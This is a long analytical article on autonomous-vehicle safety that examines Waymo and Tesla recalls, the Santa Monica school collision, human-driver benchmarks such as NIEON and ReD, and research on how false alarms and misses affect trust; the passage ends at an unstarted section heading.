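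Waymo began the recall by restricting when and where its cars could run in bad weather and changing their maps, not by fixing the software. NHTSA noted in its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the company still had to submit a description of the final remedy. The restrictions make a car less likely to encounter a flooded road but don't change how it responds to one.

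In November, by contrast, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole after a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. The car blocked one of the only passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service the same day (CBS News, 2026, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). It is unclear whether the company had made its cars more cautious about water since April. The recall also concerned faster roads than Oak Street, which is a city street.

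In August 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin drove through flexible plastic posts with nobody behind the wheel. A regular rider filmed it from the front passenger seat. The car had turned into a triangular corner of an intersection that the posts closed off to traffic. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026) reports that it stopped, crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and waited before pushing through the posts and driving on. Less than a month earlier, Tesla's head of AI had told investors that its driverless service had had no notable incidents.

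The posts had been there since at least February 2024, according to CarScoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026). Tesla does not use the detailed maps that Waymo does, so its cars work out the layout of the road as they drive. Electrek argues that the car detected the posts, since it stopped for them several times, but mistook the corner for a turning lane and then failed to find a way out.

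That makes driving on anyway the most likely failure, but the video does not rule out that the software rated the posts as harmless. If it had identified them as flexible, it may have pushed through them slowly to escape, as some human drivers would. Electrek claims that the car cannot tell plastic from concrete, which would be much more worrying, but a video of a car driving through plastic posts does not show what it would do at concrete ones.

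It is also unclear whether the software chose to drive through the posts, because companies employ remote staff who advise stuck cars. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies about the practice in February 2026, describes these staff as giving approvals or clarifications while the car drives itself. Tesla told regulators that its remote staff may also drive the car below 10 mph to move it out of a difficult spot, according to Self Driving Cars 360. Waymo told Markey that it had not used remote driving.

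A remote employee could therefore have driven the Tesla through the posts, approved the software's plan to do so, or not been involved at all. If an employee was driving, the crash shows little about how the software responds to posts, although the software still got the car stuck. If an employee approved the plan, the employee and the software were both at fault.

A remote driver drove a Tesla robotaxi up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025, and another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that safety monitors were behind the wheel in both cases. A third remote driver hit a tree stump in Houston. Electrek (2026) points out that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports would not include the successful ones. Tesla does not publish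 the total number of remote interventions, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often remote driving goes wrong.

### Gates, closed lanes and car parks

In the other recalls and investigations, the public record often does not separate failures of detection from failures of response.

Waymos hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covered 1,212 vehicles, attributed the collisions to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". A thin chain can fall between lidar beams, so some of the cars may not have detected one in time. A closed gate reflects far more lidar pulses, so a bad response is more likely than a missed detection in those collisions, but this is only an inference.

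Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. The company released new software on 7 November and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December. It said the update made such collisions much less likely but did not say what it had changed. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and it is unclear whether that car had the new software.

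Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended in July, covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human. On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. Waymo said the cars failed to recognize the signs, so this counts as a detection failure even if the sensors recorded them.

On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second explanation would mean that some cars detected the closed lane and entered it anyway.

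A passenger's account of a ride in May fits the second explanation better, though it does not prove it. Elliot Slade told a local television station that his Waymo tried to merge into other lanes on Highway 101 before it "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", according to ABC11's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Highway patrol officers followed in a car, shouting at the Waymo to stop. The attempts to merge suggest that the software had detected a problem ahead, and speeding up afterwards suggests that it no longer treated the lane as closed.

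The June update addressed both explanations. It made the software better at recognizing freeway construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. It also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones. Separately, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available. But giving closed lanes higher priority may leave a car with fewer places to go when it is trying to avoid a swerving truck.

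The June update did not end the closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It was still working on a remedy when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) appeared. The spring filing lists 13 cars on three days, but neither recall filing gives freeway mileage, so it is impossible to tell whether the June update reduced the rate of incidents.

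Tesla's Smart Summon is a driver-assistance feature for car parks that lets an owner call the car over with a phone. NHTSA investigated low-speed crashes during its use. The case ran from 6 January 2025 to 3 April 2026 and included 17 complaints to the agency, according to NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026). Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* reports that the agency closed the case because the incidents were rare and minor. Almost all the reported crashes caused only slight damage, and none involved an injury.

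The cars mostly hit parking gates, parked vehicles and short bollards. NHTSA concluded that the software or the person holding the phone had failed to detect the surroundings fully or respond to them properly, which leaves the cause unsettled. The cause is clearer in two crashes, where snow covered some or all of the forward cameras and the software did not detect the blockage. Four of Tesla's six updates improved the detection of blocked cameras. One used an occupancy network to improve the response to moving gates, and the last added detections from a separate neural network. The updates suggest that Tesla considered detection the main problem.

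### What a crash report leaves out

The crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA contain even less about the cause than the recall filings. In *Report 30270-7794* (2024), Waymo wrote that the front of the car "made contact with a utility pole". The damage score appeared only in the recall filing, about three weeks after the crash. Most crashes do not lead to a recall, so the public may never get a recall filing for them.

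Two reports from 2026 describe collisions with road debris. In San Mateo, California, in April, a piece of debris flew over the median of a highway and landed in the lane of a Waymo travelling at 63 mph. According to Waymo's *Report 30270-14629* (2026), the car "began to slow" and its front right side hit the debris. The report does not give the distance to the debris when it landed, which would determine whether the car could have stopped:

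| Distance when the debris landed | Required deceleration from 63 mph | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 13.2 m/s² | Beyond what the brakes can do |
| 60 m | 6.6 m/s² | Hard braking |
| 100 m | 4.0 m/s² | Firm braking |
| 150 m | 2.6 m/s² | Fairly gentle braking |

If the debris landed 30 metres ahead, the car could only have softened the impact. If it landed 150 metres ahead, the car should have stopped easily, and one of the three failures probably occurred. Waymo's sentence would be accurate in either case. Waymo also doesn't give the size of the debris, so the software may have been right to accept a light impact rather than brake hard in fast traffic.

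Late one evening in May, a Waymo driving at 20 mph in Phoenix approached debris on a street. It "began to maneuver to the left of the debris", but its front right side hit the debris, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-15076* (2026). A car at that speed can stop gently in about 13 metres. The software may have detected the debris too late, misjudged its width or treated a light scrape as acceptable. The report shows only that the software had begun to respond before the impact. The car needed towing, which is why Waymo had to report the crash, so the debris was not harmless.

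### When hesitation comes before a mistake

A car that slows down, pauses and then continues is often driving carefully, because slowing gently while collecting evidence is a good response to uncertainty. But the same behaviour preceded several of the failures above. One Waymo slowed before driving into flood water, and the Tesla stopped several times before driving through the posts.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off or the stop arm folded back. An observer who checked only whether the car stopped would have counted this as a success. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it.

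A car that stops for an obstacle must keep choosing to stay stopped until the obstacle is gone, and a single wrong choice can be enough to make it drive into the obstacle. If a car waits for 20 seconds, reconsiders its plan ten times a second and has an independent 1% chance each time of wrongly choosing to go, the chance of a mistake during the wait is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real choices are not independent, and good software keeps a record of why the car stopped. One Waymo followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo updated its software to respond better to such directions.

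An onlooker can learn more from what changed while the car was paused than from the fact that it paused. If a pedestrian has left the road or the car has found a way around an obstacle, it has a good reason to continue. If the posts are still standing and the car drives at them, its earlier caution deserves little credit. This test fails for objects such as empty bags, which a car can safely drive over after slowing to check. It also can't show whether the software or a remote employee chose to continue.

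## Pedestrians: braking in time or slowing in advance

A robotaxi can detect a pedestrian, classify her correctly, brake as hard as its tyres allow and still hit her because she stepped out too close to the car. The braking in such a crash may be faultless, and any mistake the car made was in choosing its speed beforehand.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from footage recorded by the school's surveillance camera and the car's own cameras. The Waymo had dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school, then turned left, and was heading north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went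 round the front of it and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argued that the car had therefore probably been speeding moments before. This is possible, but the published figures do not establish it. Hard braking from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres, so the car began to brake roughly 8 metres past the end of the zone. If it left the zone at exactly 15 mph, it had to accelerate at only about 1 metre per second squared to reach 17 mph before braking, which a car gathering speed after a turn could easily do. In that case, the Waymo was speeding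 up as it passed the queue.

The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

### How Waymo models an attentive driver

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the estimate is right, the car's quicker braking probably spared her a worse injury.

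The estimate comes from a simulated driver that Waymo calls NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), who is sober, awake and always looking at the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no real driver performs at this level, because everyone looks away at times.

Older models often used a fixed driver response time, such as 1.25 seconds for braking behind another vehicle. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes a model that measures response time from the moment something first contradicts the driver's expectations. People then respond quickly if the danger becomes obvious at once and more slowly if it develops gradually.

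*Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* describes how the company's researchers put numbers on this. They took 36 crashes and near-crashes from a study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, the vehicle ahead had braked. Two people went through the videos and marked the first surprising sign, such as brake lights coming on with no traffic in view. They also marked the moment when the vehicle ahead was growing so fast in the driver's view that the danger was certain. The researchers call the interval between the two the ramp-up time, and fitted a line to the results:

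response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

A driver responds after about 0.8 seconds if the danger becomes clear in 0.3 seconds, and after about 2 seconds if it takes 3 seconds to become clear. These response times include moving a foot to the brake pedal and the delay in the brakes.

A child running out from behind an SUV is a different kind of conflict. Waymo has fitted similar models to other situations, but its post about Santa Monica does not give the response time it used. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, does describe the braking. The simulated driver's deceleration rises by 30 metres per second squared every second until it reaches 8.3, which takes a little under 0.3 seconds. The model also simulates braking while swerving left and while swerving right, and uses the best of the three responses, whereas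 a real driver would have to choose one without knowing the result.

If Waymo used the same braking figures for Santa Monica, it is possible to work backwards from the 14 mph. The simulated driver would have started to slow only about 0.3 seconds, and 2.1 metres, before reaching the girl. A small change in response time would therefore change the answer a lot:

| Simulated driver's response | Speed at impact |
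|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds later | 16 mph |
| As Waymo modelled it | 14 mph |
| 0.1 seconds sooner | 12 mph |
| 0.2 seconds sooner | 8 mph |
| 0.3 seconds sooner | 3 mph |

Assuming equally hard braking, the robotaxi's 6 mph corresponds to responding about a quarter of a second sooner than the simulated human. That advantage is plausible, since a computer doesn't have to move a foot to the brake. But Scanlon and colleagues' model uses a single estimate of response time for each situation, so its 14 mph figure comes without a margin of error. A human only slightly quicker than the estimate would have nearly matched the car.

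The model has done reasonably well as a benchmark elsewhere. Scanlon and colleagues simulated 16 emergencies based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided a collision in 12 of them and the simulated human in 10, and the software had the lower risk of serious injury in every case. The difference is only two collisions, but the simulated human is a demanding benchmark because it avoided most of them.

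The more serious limitation is that the simulated human inherits the robotaxi's speed and position at the moment the emergency starts. Scanlon and colleagues chose this to separate how well a driver reacts to emergencies from how well the driver avoids them. They list "managing occlusions", or allowing for what the driver cannot see, among the skills the comparison leaves out. Waymo's 14 mph is therefore an estimate for an attentive driver who was also passing the queue at 17 mph.

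### What a lower speed would have changed

For equally hard braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. The Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so the difference in squares is 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car braking from about 16 mph would have stopped in the same distance. From 15 mph, the speed limit 12 metres earlier, it would have stopped with about 40 centimetres to spare under hard braking.

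This calculation assumes that the slower car begins to brake at the same distance from the girl and brakes equally hard. It ignores the short distance a car travels before its brakes act, which is shorter for a slower car, so the true threshold is slightly above 16 mph. Waymo's speeds are also rounded. If the impact was at 4 mph, the threshold would be 16.5 mph.

The calculation also treats the girl as if she were standing still. She came from the Waymo's left and was hit by the right side of its front, so she was already most of the way across its path. A car that reached her path slightly later might have missed her without stopping. But a car that had been driving more slowly since the turn would also have been further back when she ran out. It might have had plenty of room, or it might have met someone else stepping out. The calculation shows how little extra speed the car had to lose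 at that spot, but it cannot show what would have happened on a slower drive.

An attentive human could also have made up for slower reactions by slowing in advance. If the simulated driver's response time was 0.63 seconds, the shortest that the rear-end formula allows, the girl came into view about 6.9 metres ahead. A driver with the same response time and brakes who was doing 14 mph would have hit her at about 4 mph, possibly more gently than the Waymo did. At 13 mph, 4 mph slower than the robotaxi, the driver would have stopped short of her. The 13 mph result holds for any assumed response time above about 0.4 seconds.

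### Whether the girl's appearance was surprising

According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children around. The agency noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. It also intends to examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it obeys the speed limits.

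Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, wrote in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a child running out between cars is to be expected at school dropoff. Koopman argues that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver who slows down because of the surroundings, whereas Waymo's model begins only once the child is visible. Koopman had criticized the benchmark on similar grounds when Waymo first published it. *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022) called beating an unimpaired driver "only half the story", because a safe car must also avoid driving badly.

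In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. A driver who anticipates trouble needs to react quickly less often.

The two sides disagree about what a reasonable driver would have expected. In Waymo's model, the driver's response time starts at the moment of surprise, which depends on what the driver expected beforehand, and somebody has to specify that. If the driver assumes that nobody will come through the gap, the response time starts when the girl appears. But a driver who has just passed a school with children on the pavement should be prepared for a child to come through the gap, and would already be driving more slowly. Waymo and Koopman could therefore agree on every measurement of the crash and still disagree about whether 17 mph was the right speed.

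Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, partly defended Waymo in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said that Waymos keep to the speed limit, while many drivers in school zones do not, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The car was travelling 8 mph below the limit, perhaps out of deliberate caution or perhaps because it had not finished accelerating after its turn. Koopman concedes that the companies may have adapted their cars' behaviour, but gives them no credit for caution they did not claim.

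Waymo could settle much of this from its own records. If its cars pass the same spot at 25 mph at midday but 17 mph during drop-off, the software was slowing for the drop-off. If they do 17 mph there at any hour, it probably was not. The speeds of human drivers passing the queue on a school morning would show how much caution is normal there. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who now runs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. The video might be less useful than Cummings hopes, because the girl got out on the far side of her vehicle and the Suburban probably blocked much of the view. But it would show other things the car could have responded to, such as doors opening or children on the pavement.

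Slowing in advance would have delayed the car by less than two seconds here, since passing a 40-metre queue takes 5.3 seconds at 17 mph and 6.9 seconds at 13 mph. By the logic of the braking rule, that delay is worth accepting even if the chance of a child running out is tiny. The case for slowing beside every row of parked cars in a city is weaker, because the chance is much lower and the delays add up.

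No practical speed removes the risk completely. If a child can appear 2 metres in front of the car, a car whose brakes act after 0.2 seconds can stop in time only if it is going about 9 mph or slower. So the software has to estimate how likely a child is to appear in each place, using evidence such as the time of day, a crossing guard or a queue of cars outside a school. The Waymo had unusually good evidence, because it had just let a passenger out in front of the school.

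### A near miss in a crosswalk

The same disagreement arose in August 2026 over a Waymo that stopped about 13 feet from Ben Fisher's two-year-old daughter when she fell in a San Francisco crosswalk. According to Maxwell, the car was waiting at a stop sign and began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. Fisher ran forward and put her stroller between her and the car. Waymo says the car had already stopped by then and its sensors had detected both of them.

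The car had only just pulled away, so it was probably going slowly. Even from 10 mph, it could have stopped gently in 3.3 metres. If the distance of 13 feet (4 metres) is right, it could probably have stopped without Fisher's help, as Waymo claims.

Fisher's complaint does not depend on that, though. Fisher saw the car signal that it was yielding to pedestrians but did not wait to find out whether it would stop. This was sensible, because stepping in needlessly would have caused a moment of embarrassment, while trusting the signal wrongly could have killed the child. A parent in that position applies much the same rule as the car's software, with a very low threshold for stepping in.

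There is still no explanation for why the car moved off with people in the crosswalk. It may have predicted that they would be clear before it arrived, which was reasonable until the girl fell. A more cautious driver would have stayed at the line until they reached the other side, because two-year-olds often fall. The street is also part of San Francisco's Slow Streets network, which is set aside for walking and cycling. Waymo said that the car had operated safely and that the company was still working on how its cars communicate their movements to pedestrians. Clearer signals would help only if pedestrians trusted them quickly enough to act on them.

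### Which human driver to compare with

Much of the argument about pedestrians concerns which human driver to compare a robotaxi with. People who call a robotaxi safer than a human may have any of three drivers in mind, and the choice of driver changes the conclusion about Santa Monica.

| Standard | How the comparison works | Result for Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|
| Average human driver | Crashes per mile against human drivers in the same places, including drunk and distracted ones | Does not apply to a single crash |
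| Attentive human driver | A simulated driver takes over at the robotaxi's own speed and position | The robotaxi did better, at under 6 mph against about 14 mph |
| Careful and competent driver | A driver who also chooses a speed to suit the surroundings | Depends on the speed such a driver would have chosen |

Waymo does well by the first standard. Understanding AI cites the company's estimate that its cars have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. But the human average includes drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it and still take a risk outside a school that sensible parents would not accept. Koopman argues that the public judges robotaxis crash by crash, so people will not excuse an avoidable crash because the average is good.

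Comparing a robotaxi with a simulated attentive driver excludes drunkenness and distraction but does not account for speed. Kusano and colleagues also compare scores across groups of similar situations, because beating the simulated driver in every variation is impractical. A robotaxi can therefore pass while doing worse than an attentive person in some encounters.

Britain has chosen the most demanding of the three. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Kusano and colleagues quote an international standard for testing automated driving, in which one example of a target is that the system should prevent any accident a "competent and careful human driver" could have prevented. The phrase covers a driver's choice of speed as well as reactions, but meeting it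 is harder to measure, because somebody has to decide how slowly a careful driver would pass five queuing cars.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD ("Reference Driver"), a successor to its attentive driver. The company says ReD represents a careful and competent human, and can model how such a driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into an emergency. That would partly meet Koopman's objection.

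*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) models a driver who constantly predicts what others will do and changes plan when enough evidence builds up that the current plan is a bad one. The researchers tested the model on a vehicle braking ahead, an oncoming vehicle crossing into the lane and a vehicle pulling out of a side road, with only one other road user at a time. The published tests do not yet include pedestrians, such as a child hidden behind an SUV.

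In the side-road test, the researchers compared the model with people in a driving simulator. Its typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs, even though nobody had adjusted it for that situation. Like the people, it often crashed when the other vehicle came out without slowing. So the model reproduces how ordinary volunteers behave, including their failures, which makes it an odd benchmark for care and competence in situations where they often crash.

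One cause of these crashes is directly relevant to pedestrians. The model driver expects other road users to follow the rules, so it responds late when one of them doesn't. When the researchers removed that expectation, the model reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash at the side road. But it also became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, because it had to plan for everything that other vehicles could physically do. A useful benchmark would have to vary the expectation with the place and time, because always expecting good behaviour is dangerous outside a school.

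Waymo has a stake in how its reference driver behaves, because its cars look better next to a less cautious one. The company has released the model's code for research, so outsiders can test how the results change when they lower the driver's preferred speed near a school.

### After the car has hit someone

A driver's judgement still matters after an impact. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman and stopped. It then made its worst mistake, pulling over with her underneath and dragging her. Pulling over is often right after a minor crash, but not with someone under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

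The Scottsdale case in November 2025, in which a Waymo stayed on a teenage passenger's foot, went wrong in the opposite way. Accounts conflict on how the boy ended up outside the car. Waymo told the Washington Post that he opened the door and tried to get out before the car had stopped. According to the police report cited by KQED, an officer overheard him saying that the Waymo had told him to get out in the middle of the street. Both could be true if the car told him to get out while it was still braking. The recordings from inside the car should show the order of events.

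The federal incident report describes the injury as moderate, and Understanding AI found that his foot was not broken. Staying still was an error, but it is less clear which way the car should have moved. Rolling forward could have dragged him, and rolling back would have put the same wheel across his foot again. Somebody needed to find out quickly where he was and choose a direction.

The braking rule can be adapted to decide whether a car should move after hitting someone. Moving is dangerous if someone is under or against the car, but staying still is dangerous if someone is trapped or traffic is approaching. Right after the collision, the chance that the person is underneath is high, so stopping and staying still is a sensible default until there is evidence that the person is pinned.

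Sensors on a car's roof and sides have a poor view of the ground beneath it, but the software can still use what it detected earlier. If it was tracking a pedestrian just before the impact and cannot find her afterwards, she may well be under the car, and the car should not move until someone has checked. Uber's software failed to apply the same principle in 2018, when it discarded an object's history each time the object's class changed. A passenger who has just left through an open door and does not reappear on the pavement should raise a similar suspicion.

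In Santa Monica, the girl had visibly walked to the kerb, so the problem did not arise. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it waited for the police. NHTSA is still examining Waymo's response after the impact. In Scottsdale, a passer-by called for help after hearing the boy screaming.

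## How riders, other drivers and pedestrians respond

People change their behaviour after seeing a driverless car stop needlessly or fail to stop. Riders may go back to ordinary taxis after a few hard stops, and pedestrians may start stepping out in front of cars that always give way. These changes can make the cars less useful or the streets less safe, even if the software stays the same.

### False alarms, misses and trust

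Much of the early research on unreliable automation concerned aircraft, ships and factories. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *misuse* (relying on automation too much) from *disuse* (neglecting or underusing it). They concluded that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the real event is. Road hazards are rare enough that even accurate software can produce more false alarms than true ones.

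Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treated trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, so a passenger may distrust robotaxis and still take one because it is the cheapest ride home. Lee and See gave examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

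Lee and See also distinguished calibration from resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the system's abilities change. Riders who would not notice if the car started missing twice as many obstacles have poor resolution, even if their level of trust happens to suit the car as it is now.

Later researchers distinguished compliance, or acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, or continuing with other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students who tracked a target with a joystick while checking a gauge for failures. Some had an alarm to help with the gauge. One version caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. Another gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the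 40 failures.

The alarm that missed failures reduced only reliance. The alarm with many false positives reduced both compliance and reliance, because students doubted it when it sounded and neglected the joystick to check the gauge when it was silent. On a score for telling failures from normal readings, students without an alarm averaged 3.03, those whose alarm missed failures averaged 2.61, and those whose alarm gave many false positives averaged 2.04. The false-positive group would therefore have done better with no alarm.

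Results from research on drivers are more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) tested young drivers on short dashcam clips, with beeps to warn of hazards. In the first experiment, 46 drivers watched clips that all contained a hazard, and the only errors were missing or mistimed beeps. A beep half a second before the hazard began made drivers respond about 0.4 seconds sooner. In the second, with 48 drivers, half the clips contained no hazard and some beeps were false alarms. The beeps gave no benefit, whether they were right in 80% of clips or only 50%.

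The drivers in the second experiment were already finding about 93% of the hazards, so the beeps could not help much. Song and Wolfe also point to simulator studies in which drivers kept responding to warnings despite false alarms. Those studies had eight or fewer false alarms per session, compared with at least 20 in their own work. People may tolerate a few false alarms but stop listening after dozens.

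These findings apply most directly to driver assistance. Tesla owners typically pressed the accelerator to override needless braking on highways, and a driver who gets into that habit may also override a justified stop. Robotaxi passengers have no alarm to ignore because the car does the braking, so for them disuse means not booking another ride.

### Experiments with automated cars

In simulated self-driving cars, misses seem to reduce people's reported trust more than false alarms do. Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust*, put 80 people in a simulated car that drove itself but sometimes needed them to take over (SAE Level 3). Each drive had 12 events, and the system made four false alarms, four misses, two of each, or no errors, depending on the group. Participants did a visual search task during the drive and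 filled in a trust questionnaire afterwards.

Trust was clearly lower after misses than after false alarms. The reported test statistic (t = 3.82) implies a medium to large gap of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers paired the ratings. This does not contradict Dixon and colleagues, who measured task performance rather than trust. Misses can also cause crashes on a real road, and the experiment penalized them by taking away points when participants took over too late and the emergency brakes came on.

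Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, reported the same order among 30 people in a driving simulator. Each made 16 approaches to a foggy intersection, where a screen advised them to brake or continue, and rated their trust after each one. However, the paper's two descriptions of the false-alarm and miss events contradict each other, so its support for the order is weak. More clearly, reliable advice raised trust but left people less aware of what was happening around them, which is a problem for any system that needs a human to catch its mistakes.

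Trust can also recover quickly. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people watched YouTube videos while a simulated Level 3 car drove them along a motorway for about 15 minutes. They rated their trust eight times per drive on a scale of 1 to 7. In the last drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by an average of 31% among people who experienced the swerves early in the drive and 35% among those who experienced them late, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The early group regained full trust before the drive ended.

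Ebinger and colleagues interpret this recovery as a sign that drivers adjust their trust well, but it could equally be a sign of overtrust. A car that leaves its lane twice in 15 minutes is dangerous, and the participants had no evidence that anyone had fixed the fault. They had only seen the car drive normally for another ten minutes or so.

An earlier drive in the same experiment had heavy rain, small swerves within the lane and a threat of losing money for poor driving. Trust averaged 3.77 in that drive, compared with 5.72 in a sunny drive with no swerves. This 34% drop was about as large as the one after the serious swerves, so conditions can affect trust as much as a dangerous mistake does. The study did not test needless stops, which might reduce trust less because they keep the car in its lane.

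People also comment on late braking. In *The future of mobility-as-a-service* (2023), one participant felt that an automated car approached crosswalks with pedestrians too quickly and should have slowed earlier. Another disliked how its braking jolted the car. Both still said their trust grew over time, as did 12 of the 24 people who began the study with the car. One participant's trust rose most after the car reacted to a complex situation before the participant could. Such a reaction can impress people even if the car detected the hazard late.

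### Showing riders what the car has detected

Waymo and Tesla both have in-car displays that show riders some of what the car is doing. In a survey of 30 people for *What's Happening* (2025), 21 said they felt uneasy when they could not understand a driverless car's behaviour, and 27 expected to trust it more if it explained its actions. These are a small group's predictions about their own feelings.

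The review *Information vs situation* describes an experiment that measured people's physical reactions during a virtual-reality ride. Riders who saw a complete picture of the car's surroundings had more to take in but felt less stressed. They were also more willing to try a real driverless car afterwards. This shows that a display can raise trust, but a display that always looked reassuring might also raise trust in a car that drives badly.

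Wrong explanations lower trust even if the car drives well. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed 232 people videos of a simulated driverless car in situations such as stopping for a pedestrian who had jumped into the road. Each person watched nine scenes in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, but one version had a correct explanation, another gave the right action but the wrong reason, and the third got both wrong.

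After each video, participants rated their comfort in relying on the car, their wish to take control, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving. Wrong explanations worsened all four ratings, especially when the error was larger or the scene more dangerous. Participants were mostly young, with an average age of about 24, and watching a video carries none of the risk of a real ride.

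The wrong explanations in this experiment made trust less accurate, because participants lost confidence in driving that had not changed. In a real car, losing confidence for this reason could be sensible. If a car announces that it is stopping for a cyclist when the person ahead is on foot, the software may have misclassified the person, and that kind of error affected the braking in the Uber crash.

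Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts often failed to notice wrong explanations and believed the system anyway. Other studies they cite disagree about whether explanations reduce or increase overreliance. A correct explanation can also mislead, because a screen that shows detected objects leaves out how the software rates them. Waymo's software detected the utility pole in Phoenix but gave it a low damage score, so a display might have shown the pole correctly just before the car hit it.

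Explanations are probably most useful when riders can't see why the car stopped. A message about the service boundary would have explained the stop to the passenger on the Miami on-ramp. To learn whether displays help riders judge cars more accurately overall, researchers would have to put the same display in a good car and a worse one, then check whether riders with the display told the cars apart better than riders without it. Kaufman and colleagues' car always drove well, so their experiment could not test this.

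### The pedestrian's game of chicken

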